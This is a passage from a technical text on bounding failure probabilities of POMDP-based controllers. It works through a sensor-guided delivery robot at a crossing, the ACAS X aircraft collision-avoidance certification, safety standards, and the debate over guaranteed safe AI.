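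- **Per-step CVaR**, their own proposal, applies it to the immediate cost over the states in the current belief. The planner assumes that the robot is in one of the worst states it might be in, and averages over the future as usual. An existing planner needs only a new cost function.

The static and iterated versions of CVaR can mislead a safety team because the cost at each step is averaged over the belief before CVaR is applied. When the two-look robot goes, its belief assigns a probability of 0.0017 to an obstruction. If a collision costs 1, the cost of going is 0.0017, and the total for a run never exceeds that figure. The CVaR of this total is therefore at most 0.0017 for every α, even though an actual collision costs 1.

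*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses the same definition. It computes lower and upper bounds on static CVaR from a simplified model, allowing for the difference between that model and the original, and discards actions whose bounds show them to be worse than another action. The bounds can speed up planning, but they don't limit the CVaR of the physical damage.

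The guarantees also differ greatly in strength. Consider a fixed policy with five steps of planning, costs between 0 and 1, no discount, α = 0.1, and 10,000 sampled next beliefs at every branch. At 95% confidence, the formula for per-step CVaR limits the sampling error to 0.68. Under the formula for iterated CVaR, from Pariente and Indelman (2026), *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, the estimate could be too low by about 5,600, because the error can grow by a factor of 1/α at every step. Both bounds are too loose to certify a limit of 0.002. The per-step method also needs an allowance for the difference between its samples and the true belief, and the theorem that provides this allowance requires more than the 200 samples per belief used in the experiments.

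Simulating a finished controller gives a statistical bound, but a tight bound on the tail takes many runs. The 2026 paper on accelerated evaluation restates Thomas and Learned-Miller's formula for an upper bound on CVaR. If damage can't exceed 10 and α is 0.01, the 95% upper bound with fewer than about 15,000 runs is 10, the maximum possible damage. If 1,000 of 100,000 runs of the slow robot end in damage of 1, the bound is 4.5, although the true CVaR is 1.

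In the experiments, per-step CVaR changed what the robot did. One task had danger zones where each step earned 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0. Over 500 runs, a standard planner called POMCPOW averaged 4.03 steps per run in these zones, and the per-step CVaR version averaged 0.04. In a task where the robot pushes an object past an obstacle, collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal also fell, from 64% to 33%. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α.

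The first result is weaker evidence against expected values than it looks. The designers had combined gains and losses into one reward, and maximizing it did not require the standard planner to avoid the danger zones. Computing a separate value for the probability of losing 90 would have revealed the danger without CVaR.

### The risk when someone is there

The two-look robot's probability of collision is 0.001 averaged over all crossings, but 0.1² = 0.01 at a blocked crossing. The second figure is the one that matters to a person standing there, and unlike the average, it doesn't depend on how often crossings are blocked.

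For a fixed controller, limiting the risk in every hidden state needs no new mathematics. The alpha-vector for collisions, (0, 0.01), already lists those risks, so the team applies the limit to its largest entry instead of to the weighted average. A recursively constrained POMDP applies the limit at every belief, which is a weaker requirement because a belief still averages over clear and blocked crossings. After two "clear" readings, for example, the risk at the current belief is 0.0017, although the risk at a blocked crossing is 0.01.

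Finding a policy that meets such a limit is harder. Suppose the collision probability at a blocked crossing may be at most 0.002, with two looks available. Every deterministic policy that ever crosses has a risk of at least 0.01 there, so a deterministic robot must always take the detour, and it arrives on time with probability 0.95. If the robot instead chooses at random on arrival, using the two-look policy with probability 0.2 and the detour otherwise, its risk at a blocked crossing is exactly 0.002 and it arrives on time with probability 0.9556.

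Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study policies that must do well from every possible hidden starting state in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. They prove that with n starting states, a random choice among at most n deterministic policies is enough. Their practical algorithm lists each plan's expected reward from each starting state and discards any plan that another matches or beats from every start. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary planning for a fixed number of steps, so it can be solved with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. A five-step mission in a RockSample problem with 574 reachable states and 35 possible starts took 13 minutes to solve, and the longest mission they solved had seven steps.

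The problem can be easier when states are visible and success must be nearly certain. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that sees its state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For a fixed number of environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the robot can get its worst-case success probability arbitrarily close to 1. The robot doesn't need to randomise to do this, but it may need to when the best achievable probability is below 1.

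Choosing a policy at random is a questionable way to protect a pedestrian, because the limit of 0.002 applies to the risk before the robot makes its choice. When it selects the two-look policy, the person in front of it still faces a risk of 0.01. A team that objects to this has to either require a deterministic policy and accept more detours, or allow a third look, which reduces the risk at a blocked crossing to 0.001 if the errors are independent.

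### Many crossings and many robots

The two-look robot's 63% chance of a collision over 1,000 independent crossings applies to a single robot. A fleet of 500 such robots, each making 40 crossings a day, would have 20 collisions a day on average, even though every robot stayed within its limit per crossing.

Suppose the operator wants at most a 1% chance of any collision in a robot's lifetime. If the robot makes 1,000 crossings, the risk per crossing can be about 0.00001, which takes four "clear" readings if errors are independent. If it makes 100,000, the risk per crossing can be about 0.0000001, which takes six. With the glare from the earlier sensor model, four readings leave a risk of 0.0009 per crossing, about ninety times too high even for the shorter lifetime, and the robot would need twelve. Errors with a common cause therefore matter much more for a lifetime limit than for a limit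 per crossing.

These are still expected values, and the team only has to state the exposure and compute the probability for it. But the average alone doesn't show how the collisions are distributed. Compare two fleets:

- In one, every robot has a risk of 0.001 per crossing.
- In the other, one robot in a hundred has a broken camera that always reports "clear", and the rest never miss an obstruction.

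Both fleets average one collision per robot over 1,000 crossings. In the first, 63% of the robots collide at least once. In the second, 1% do, but each of those collides about 100 times if nobody stops it. More looks would help the first fleet but not the second, which needs its broken cameras replaced. The team can distinguish the two fleets by adding the camera's condition to the state and computing a value for each condition.

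If a robot runs missions forever, a small risk of failure on each one makes eventual failure certain. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) use this in a proof in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. They take a robot that may or may not be able to guarantee its safety, and add random resets that return it to the start as long as it has not failed. The robot earns 1 for every safe step and 0 after a failure. If some policy guarantees safety, the best long-run average reward is 1. If none does, every policy eventually fails with probability 1, and the average is 0. Even a crude approximation of the average, with an error below one half, would therefore be enough to determine whether guaranteed safety is possible. Determining this takes exponential time in the worst case.

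### When the requirement is "never"

A solver that approximates probabilities can't distinguish a robot that never collides from one that collides with a probability of one in a billion. "Never" can mean that the failure probability is exactly zero (almost-sure safety) or that no possible run ends in failure (worst-case safety).

In a finite model, a robot that avoids a hazard with probability 1 avoids it on every possible run, because a failure happens after a finite sequence of events, and any such sequence that is possible has a positive probability. A robot that reaches a goal with probability 1 may still have possible runs on which it never does. For example, a robot whose wheels slip half the time eventually gets through a doorway with probability 1, although a run in which it slips forever is possible.

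Whether a robot can be almost surely safe depends only on which events are possible, as with the shield that tracks possible states. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) calls such a set of states the support of the belief. If the robot can succeed from some set, it can also succeed from any smaller set within it, because it has fewer possibilities to allow for. For safety, the calculation is a process of elimination, which *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) describes as a greatest fixed point:

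1. Keep every set that contains no unsafe state.
2. Delete each set from which every action might lead outside the sets that are left.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The robot can stay safe forever from any of the remaining sets. The elimination takes time linear in the size of the model whose states are these sets, but there can be 2ⁿ − 1 of them when the original model has n states. That is 65,535 sets for the 16-state TaxiNet model and more than 10¹⁵ for a model with 50 states.

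At the crossing, noisy readings never rule out an obstruction, so only the detour is certain to be safe. This is true even if the sensor misses only one obstruction in a billion. If the miss rate were exactly zero, a single "clear" reading would rule out an obstruction and the robot could cross safely, however many false alarms the sensor raised.

The guarantee therefore depends on the zeros in the sensor table, and no number of trials can prove that a probability is exactly zero. A claim that something never happens needs a physical reason, such as a gate that locks mechanically while someone is on the crossing. Without such a reason, it is more honest to state a probability, and with noisy sensors a probabilistic guarantee is often the only kind the robot can meet while still doing its job.

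A team also cannot get around the problem by finding ever-better policies. *Revelations* (2024) proves that if policies can bring the probability of staying safe forever arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy achieves exactly 1. If no policy achieves 1, the probability has a fixed upper bound below 1 under every policy.

Goals differ because the probability of reaching one can get arbitrarily close to 1 without ever equalling 1. For example, with unlimited looks, the robot could report the state of the crossing with an arbitrarily small probability of error, but never zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

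### A sensor under attack

An observation model treats errors as random draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker picks the moment when an error does the most damage. Suppose somebody can make the camera report "clear" at a blocked crossing once per visit. If the attacker has to choose the look in advance, the robot collides whenever the sensor misses on the other look, which has probability 0.1. If the attacker can see the sensor's output first, the attack works unless both looks would have detected the obstruction, so the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With one crossing in ten blocked, the overall figures against this second attacker are:

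| "Clear" readings needed before going | No attack | One altered reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0028 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00037 |

The robot restores the safety margin by looking four times. If the attacker can alter every reading, the robot hits every obstruction no matter how often it looks, so it needs a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Each figure in the table is the expected value for one attack. The property requires a bound over all attacks, so the model has to be a game in which the robot maximises its value and the attacker minimises it. In a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, the robot has noisy sensors and the attacker knows the true state. The robot may have to randomise, for example so that the attacker can't predict when it will look.

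Point-based bounds extend to these games. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) adapts the polygon method for neural perception. The backup now solves a linear program to find the robot's action probabilities and the plan that follows, and the resulting lower bound never exceeds the game's true value. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the same solver, which returns lower and upper bounds that differ at the starting belief by at most a tolerance the user sets.

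A weaker attacker can only choose one sensor model from a finite list, before the mission starts. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that when movements and readings involve no randomness, planning against this attacker for a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete if the attacker can act at every step. The restriction helps less when movements are random. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, like the general one, even if the environments differ only in their sensors. This includes cases where the sensor labels every state uniquely but the robot doesn't know which labelling applies. If there were a single known labelling, the robot could plan in polynomial time.

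A game isn't always the right model of interference. If vandals spray paint on cameras at a measured rate, without regard to the robot's policy, the paint should be modeled like glare, as a fault in the hidden state that occurs at that rate. The game's worst-case analysis would instead assume that the paint always appears at the worst moment. A game model also requires a list of what the attacker can do, and testing can't confirm that the list is complete, because the next attacker may have better equipment.

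### Comparing one run with another

Some requirements compare runs with one another. Suppose the obstructions are pedestrians, and the sensor misses 5% of those in light clothing and 30% of those in dark clothing. If 80% wear light clothing, the average miss rate is 0.1, the same as in the original table. After two looks, the robot hits 0.25% of the pedestrians in light clothing and 9% of those in dark clothing, a risk 36 times as high. The overall collision probability is 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.09) = 0.002, twice the figure computed from the average miss rate.

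Adding clothing to the state gives a separate value for each clothing group, and the team can set a limit on each. Requiring the risks to be nearly equal means comparing two values under the same policy. To prove that the difference is small, the team needs an upper bound on the higher risk and a lower bound on the other. Most safety claims need only an upper bound. The team should still keep the separate limits, because a robot that detects everyone equally badly would also have nearly equal risks.

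Privacy depends on a comparison too. Suppose a delivery robot uses the back entrance on 90% of its visits to an empty house and on 30% of its visits to an occupied one. A burglar who thinks a house is empty with probability 0.1 sees the robot go to the back and raises that probability to 0.25. After three such visits in one week, it is 0.75. The robot reveals whether a house is empty by behaving differently at empty and occupied houses, even though using the back entrance breaks no rule on any single visit.

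Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Logics such as HyperPCTL can express hyperproperties that involve probabilities. If the controller is fixed and the team only wants to compare the probability of one visible event in two situations, two ordinary calculations are enough. If the team has to compare runs step by step, the standard approach combines two copies of the model, which turns 10,000 states into 100 million.

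Skalse and Abate discuss related requirements about what the robot could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can violate this requirement without ever trying to return, so its path alone doesn't show whether it complied. They prove that a single reward typically can't express such tasks. In a fixed and fully known model with visible states, though, the team can compute which states allow a return, mark all others as unsafe, and treat the requirement as ordinary avoidance.

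### Hazards outside the model

In the model, the crossing is either clear or blocked. This leaves out hazards such as an open manhole or a car that arrives when the robot is halfway across. If q is the probability, per crossing, of harm from anything the model leaves out, the true risk is at most 0.001 + q. No solver can compute q, because the model has no state in which such harm occurs. The more elaborate formalisms have the same limit. CVaR covers only the damage in the cost function, a game covers only the listed attacks, and a guarantee of "never" holds only for the events the model allows.

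The team could add a state called "other hazard", but it would still have to find the probability q of entering that state. Experience in service can provide an upper limit on q. If the permitted risk is 0.002 and 0.001 of it is already used up, q can be at most 0.001. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 crossings without any such harm. The result applies only to similar conditions, so 3,000 crossings in summer provide no evidence about black ice.

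Sensor readings can sometimes show that the model is wrong before anyone is hurt. In the crossing model, the two looks disagree with probability 0.32 if the way is clear and 0.18 if it is blocked, or 0.306 on average. If the robot always takes both looks, the team should expect about 306 disagreements in 1,000 crossings, with a standard deviation of 15. A count of 450 would mean that at least one assumption is false, although it wouldn't show which one. Counting disagreements doesn't reveal every hazard. For example, if the sensor looks through a glass door, it reports "clear" both times, so the looks agree and the robot drives into the door.

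## Using a bound in a safety case

In a safety case, a value bound shows that the controller's failure probability is below a certain number if the model is right. The team still has to show that the model fits the real machine, that the test data justify the model's parameters, and that somebody will notice if either stops being true.

### A safety case for the crossing robot

The team could write the safety case below for the two-look robot. The numbers come from an invented trial in which the team recorded both looks at every blocked crossing, so the bound doesn't assume that the two looks' errors are independent.

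| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot hits an obstruction that is already on the crossing with probability at most 0.002 per crossing. |
| Operating conditions | Forty listed crossings, in daylight and without snow, at up to 6 km/h, with the tested camera and software version. |
| Model evidence | The robot can hit such an obstruction only if both looks miss it, because the software goes only after two "clear" readings and treats a missing reading as "blocked". |
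| Data evidence | On 400 of 4,000 randomly chosen visits the crossing was blocked, which gives an upper limit of 0.110. On 20 of 2,000 other visits to blocked crossings both looks missed the obstruction, which gives an upper limit of 0.0154. Each limit has 97.5% confidence. |
| Computed bound | 0.110 × 0.0154 = 0.0017, which leaves a safety margin of 0.0003. |
| Independent check | A second engineer rebuilds the model from the written requirement, repeats the calculation in exact arithmetic, and replays the recorded images through the release software. |
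| Monitoring | Every month the team stages 200 obstructions across the operating conditions and counts the double misses. It also logs how often crossings are blocked. |
| Withdrawal | The robots take the detour everywhere if a month produces seven or more double misses, if the yearly share of blocked crossings exceeds 0.110, or if the camera, software, speed or route changes. |

A reviewer can challenge each part separately. If all 2,000 blocked visits were in one dry summer month, the arithmetic is still right, but the data don't support a claim about November. If the software can also start the robot moving after a reboot, the model evidence fails, and more sensor data can't fix that.

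The claim deliberately excludes people who step onto the crossing after the second look and hazards that the model leaves out. These need separate claims, and the risk limits across all the claims must add up to an acceptable total.

The monthly test is likely to catch only large faults. If the double-miss rate is 0.01, fewer than one month in 200 will have seven or more double misses by chance. If a scratched lens raises the rate to 0.05, the test will catch it nearly nine times in ten. But the claim fails once the rate exceeds about 0.018, which is 0.002 divided by 0.110, and one month's test would detect a rate just above that less than one time in ten. The team should therefore also add up the results over several months. The team should investigate any collision in service, but a single collision wouldn't disprove the claim, which allows up to two per 1,000 crossings.

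### Confidence in the data and probability in the model

Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. The collision probability at crossings is therefore at most 0.0017, with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to how often a trial of this kind produces valid limits.

The same trial supports other pairs:

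| Confidence | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0017 |
| 99% | 0.00195 |
| 99.9% | 0.0023 |

The robot passes at 99% confidence and fails at 99.9%. A team should choose the confidence level before the trial, because after seeing the data it could pick whichever level let the robot pass.

Some managers will ask for one overall collision probability. Computing it takes two more ingredients: a probability that the limits are valid, which requires a prior, and an assumption about the risk if they aren't. Suppose the limits are valid with probability 0.95. If the collision probability would otherwise be 0.0033, the overall figure is at most

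0.95 × 0.0017 + 0.05 × 0.0033 = 0.0018

If the robot would otherwise collide at every crossing, the figure is 0.052. That assumption is implausible after only 20 double misses in 2,000 visits, but the 95% alone doesn't rule it out. The merged number could be above or below the limit, depending on an assumption the reader can't see.

Merging the confidence and the collision probability also hides what the team should do next. If the confidence is too low, the team needs more trials. If the collision probability is too high even with plenty of data, the team needs a better sensor or a third look.

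### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

A controller built with a POMDP approximation has gone through certification for aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its engineers wrote a large set of rules that assume pilots will comply. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

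MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a different approach for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Early work such as *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) led to ACAS X, which replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain how they computed the table. Katz, Moss and colleagues follow the system through to certification in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

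For climb and descend advisories, the state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A near-collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The optimisation treats the state as known and works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table of the expected penalty for each combination of state and advisory.

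State uncertainty comes in during the flight. Once a second, the system updates its belief about the state, which it stores as a set of weighted samples. It then applies QMDP, averaging each advisory's costs over the belief and choosing the advisory with the lowest average. Suppose the table has these costs (invented for illustration):

| Advisory | If the intruder will pass above | If it will pass below | Average at 60% above | Average at 90% above |
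|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.272 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

At 60% the system waits, and at 90% it tells the pilot to descend. A system that acted on the most likely state would already tell the pilot to descend at 60%, and four times in ten it would send the aircraft towards the intruder. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the delay surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS doesn't wait in this way.

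The expected cost in the table is not a bound on the accident rate, because it adds penalties for the nuisance of alerts to penalties for near-collisions. QMDP also underestimates this cost, since it assumes that the uncertainty will be gone after the next step. The system on the aircraft doesn't follow the table alone. It adds costs during the flight, for example to prevent descend advisories near the ground or to stop two aircraft from choosing conflicting manoeuvres. The table is used to design the controller, so the safety evidence had to come from testing the finished system.

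### What the regulators accepted

The main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The risk ratio is this probability with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without one. In their 2012 simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS. These ratios imply a reduction of about 47%, which they report, although they also give the figure as 54%. ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories, because the model used to compute its table did not include such approaches.

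This comparison requires a less accurate model than estimating an absolute probability does. If the simulation has twice as many dangerous encounters as real airspace, but in the same mix of types, the estimated accident rate doubles while the risk ratio stays the same. An error in the mix can still distort the ratio.

Europe ran its own tests. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for air traffic research, counts 17 fast-time simulations and one real-time simulation in its validation of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. For the regulator's decision, the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL then tested an updated algorithm. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares it with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours:

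| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow their advisories | 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety benefit when one pilot does not | About 47% greater |
| Total number of advisories | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85%, compared with 97% |
| Safety when both aircraft have a system, 5,000 to 13,500 feet | Slightly worse |

EUROCONTROL aimed for 95% confidence, missed it for some results because of limited resources, and exceeded 99% for many others. It reports the confidence ranges separately from the estimated differences, as a safety case should. But these ranges cover only the random variation between simulated encounters. The encounter model came from about 12 million flight hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and the simulations represent roughly 2,500 flight hours for each hour recorded. Running more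 simulations would narrow the ranges without adding information about real traffic. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring the system in service, to catch risks that the recorded encounters don't contain.

Other methods looked for problems that an average can miss. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely ways a simulated encounter can end in a near-collision. It finds weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they matter. Formal analysis, also used during development, covers every possible outcome under stated assumptions, which can be restrictive. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) responds to earlier proofs that limited how the other aircraft could manoeuvre.

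Katz and colleagues count 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns, followed by nine months of ordinary flying across the United States. Testers used the scripted flights to check the simulation tools and gather pilots' reactions, and the nine months of ordinary flying led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. Neither could have measured the accident rate directly, because passenger jets now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours.

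Regulators then certified equipment against a shared specification. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) dates the acceptance of ACAS X by RTCA, the US standards body, to 20 September 2018. The specification contains the algorithm itself as computer code, so manufacturers implement the same logic instead of designing their own. In Europe, EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed certification rules that refer to the European edition of this specification, including the algorithm that EUROCONTROL had tested. (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency.)

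EASA's final opinion under the same title (2024) recommended allowing ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS. One comment during the consultation asked EASA to require ACAS Xa on new aircraft. EASA declined because the overall improvement was "not sufficiently proven to justify a mandate", but it committed to monitoring the introduction. EASA's evidence consisted of simulated outcomes and operational experience, not the expected costs in the table.

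### ACAS Xu and the sensor model

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it can also tell an aircraft to turn. The sensor model matters more for ACAS Xu because some small aircraft carry no transponder, so the system may have to find them with radar or cameras. ACAS Xu was still undergoing dedicated validation exercises in Europe as of February 2026, according to workshop slides (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

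Kraske and colleagues use ACAS Xu as an example of a controller that engineers should validate across a range of observation models, because its designers computed it with an approximate observation model. The delivery robot needs the same tolerance analysis. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies for collision avoidance have relied heavily on large sets of simulated encounters and have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. If that is right, the studies have tested these systems less thoroughly than a reader would assume from the number of simulated hours.

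Replacing the table with a neural network adds another step to check, because evidence about the original table doesn't apply to a network that sometimes disagrees with it. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce tables like those of ACAS X in much less memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses two such networks as test cases and points out that a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

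### Standards and required failure rates

The main standards for automated vehicles and machines leave room for a computed probability bound, but none of them accepts one as sufficient:

- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with road-vehicle hazards that arise without a component failing, such as a camera misreading a scene. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and gathers evidence that the vehicle meets it. A bound can be part of that evidence.
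- UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous products, including measurements in service that can show when a claim no longer holds. It doesn't prescribe an acceptable accident rate.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the quality of the data and the argument that the AI component is safe enough.
- EASA's guidance on machine learning (second issue, 2024) comes closest to asking for a bound. It expects applicants to quantify how much worse a trained network may perform on new data. Such a figure could go into an observation model, but it isn't a bound on accidents.
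- The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a risk assessment and sends some safety components with self-evolving behaviour to an independent assessor. It sets no general limit on accident probability.

More specialised documents set numerical limits much stricter than 0.002 per crossing. Certification guidance for large aircraft uses about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety functions of machine controls, has a widely used level that allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The ISO limit covers control system failures, not misread images, so it doesn't apply directly to the delivery robot, but it gives a sense of scale. At four crossings an hour, the robot's bound of 0.0017 per crossing amounts to 0.0068 per hour, almost 7,000 times the ISO limit.

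Solvers that search for the best policy are far less precise than this. HSVI-RP's bounds on the 20-by-20 grid, one of its best results, were still 0.001 apart. Once the team has fixed the controller, precision is no longer the obstacle, because exact arithmetic can verify a probability of 10⁻⁹ as easily as one of 0.002.

The data are much harder to get. To reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, the robot needs a collision probability of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per crossing. If 11% of crossings are blocked, the probability that it misses an obstruction on every look must be at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Showing this directly at 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million blocked crossings with no such miss. A team can avoid a trial of that size by combining sensors and assuming that they fail independently, but the safety case then depends on that assumption.

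### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. In the crossing example, these would be the POMDP, the limit of 0.002 and the model checker.

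Critics object that models of the physical world can't be good enough to support such a guarantee. A crossing has a short list of relevant states, and the team can count how often each occurs, but nobody has such a list for an AI system that writes software, advises a government or designs organisms. Such a system might cause harm through a person's reaction to a message, or through a biological process that nobody has measured. A proof about the model would then give people unwarranted confidence in the system.

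Dalrymple and colleagues require a model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, but it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should err towards overestimating danger. The level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. This works well for narrow tasks, but caution also limits what a system can do. If the range of error rates is wide enough, a robust planner sends the delivery robot on the detour every time. For an open-ended system, a model that allowed for every possible harm might rule out almost everything useful.

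Another reply is that AI systems can learn their models and measure how wrong they are. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes this case and points to methods that learn simplified models with a measurable error. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model is wrong by at most ε about the probability of any next event. Over T steps, the computed failure probability is then wrong by at most

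T · ε

With ε = 0.0001, the error over three steps is at most 0.0003, which would use up the crossing robot's entire safety margin. Over 10,000 steps the maximum error reaches 1, which leaves no guarantee. The measured ε also has to hold in situations the system hasn't met yet, which is what the critics doubt.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that the safety of a learned world model can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy. Errors can also enter through the sensors, the system's memory, or the way it evaluates and carries out plans, and they can persist when the model learns from its own results. A model that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong in the rare situations that lead to accidents.

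ACAS X partly supports both sides. Its designers modelled a dangerous physical situation well enough to build a controller that outperformed the old one in simulation, which counts against the view that such models are useless. But the situation lasts about a minute and can be described with a few numbers, and regulators still wanted simulations, flight tests and monitoring. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against guarantees for open-ended AI systems than against guarantees for a machine with a narrow job.

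A more modest version of the proposal would guarantee only part of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It adds that guarantees can apply to individual modules, which leaves less for people to control. In the delivery robot, the guaranteed module could be the program that permits a crossing only after two "clear" readings, while an unpredictable foundation model chooses the route.
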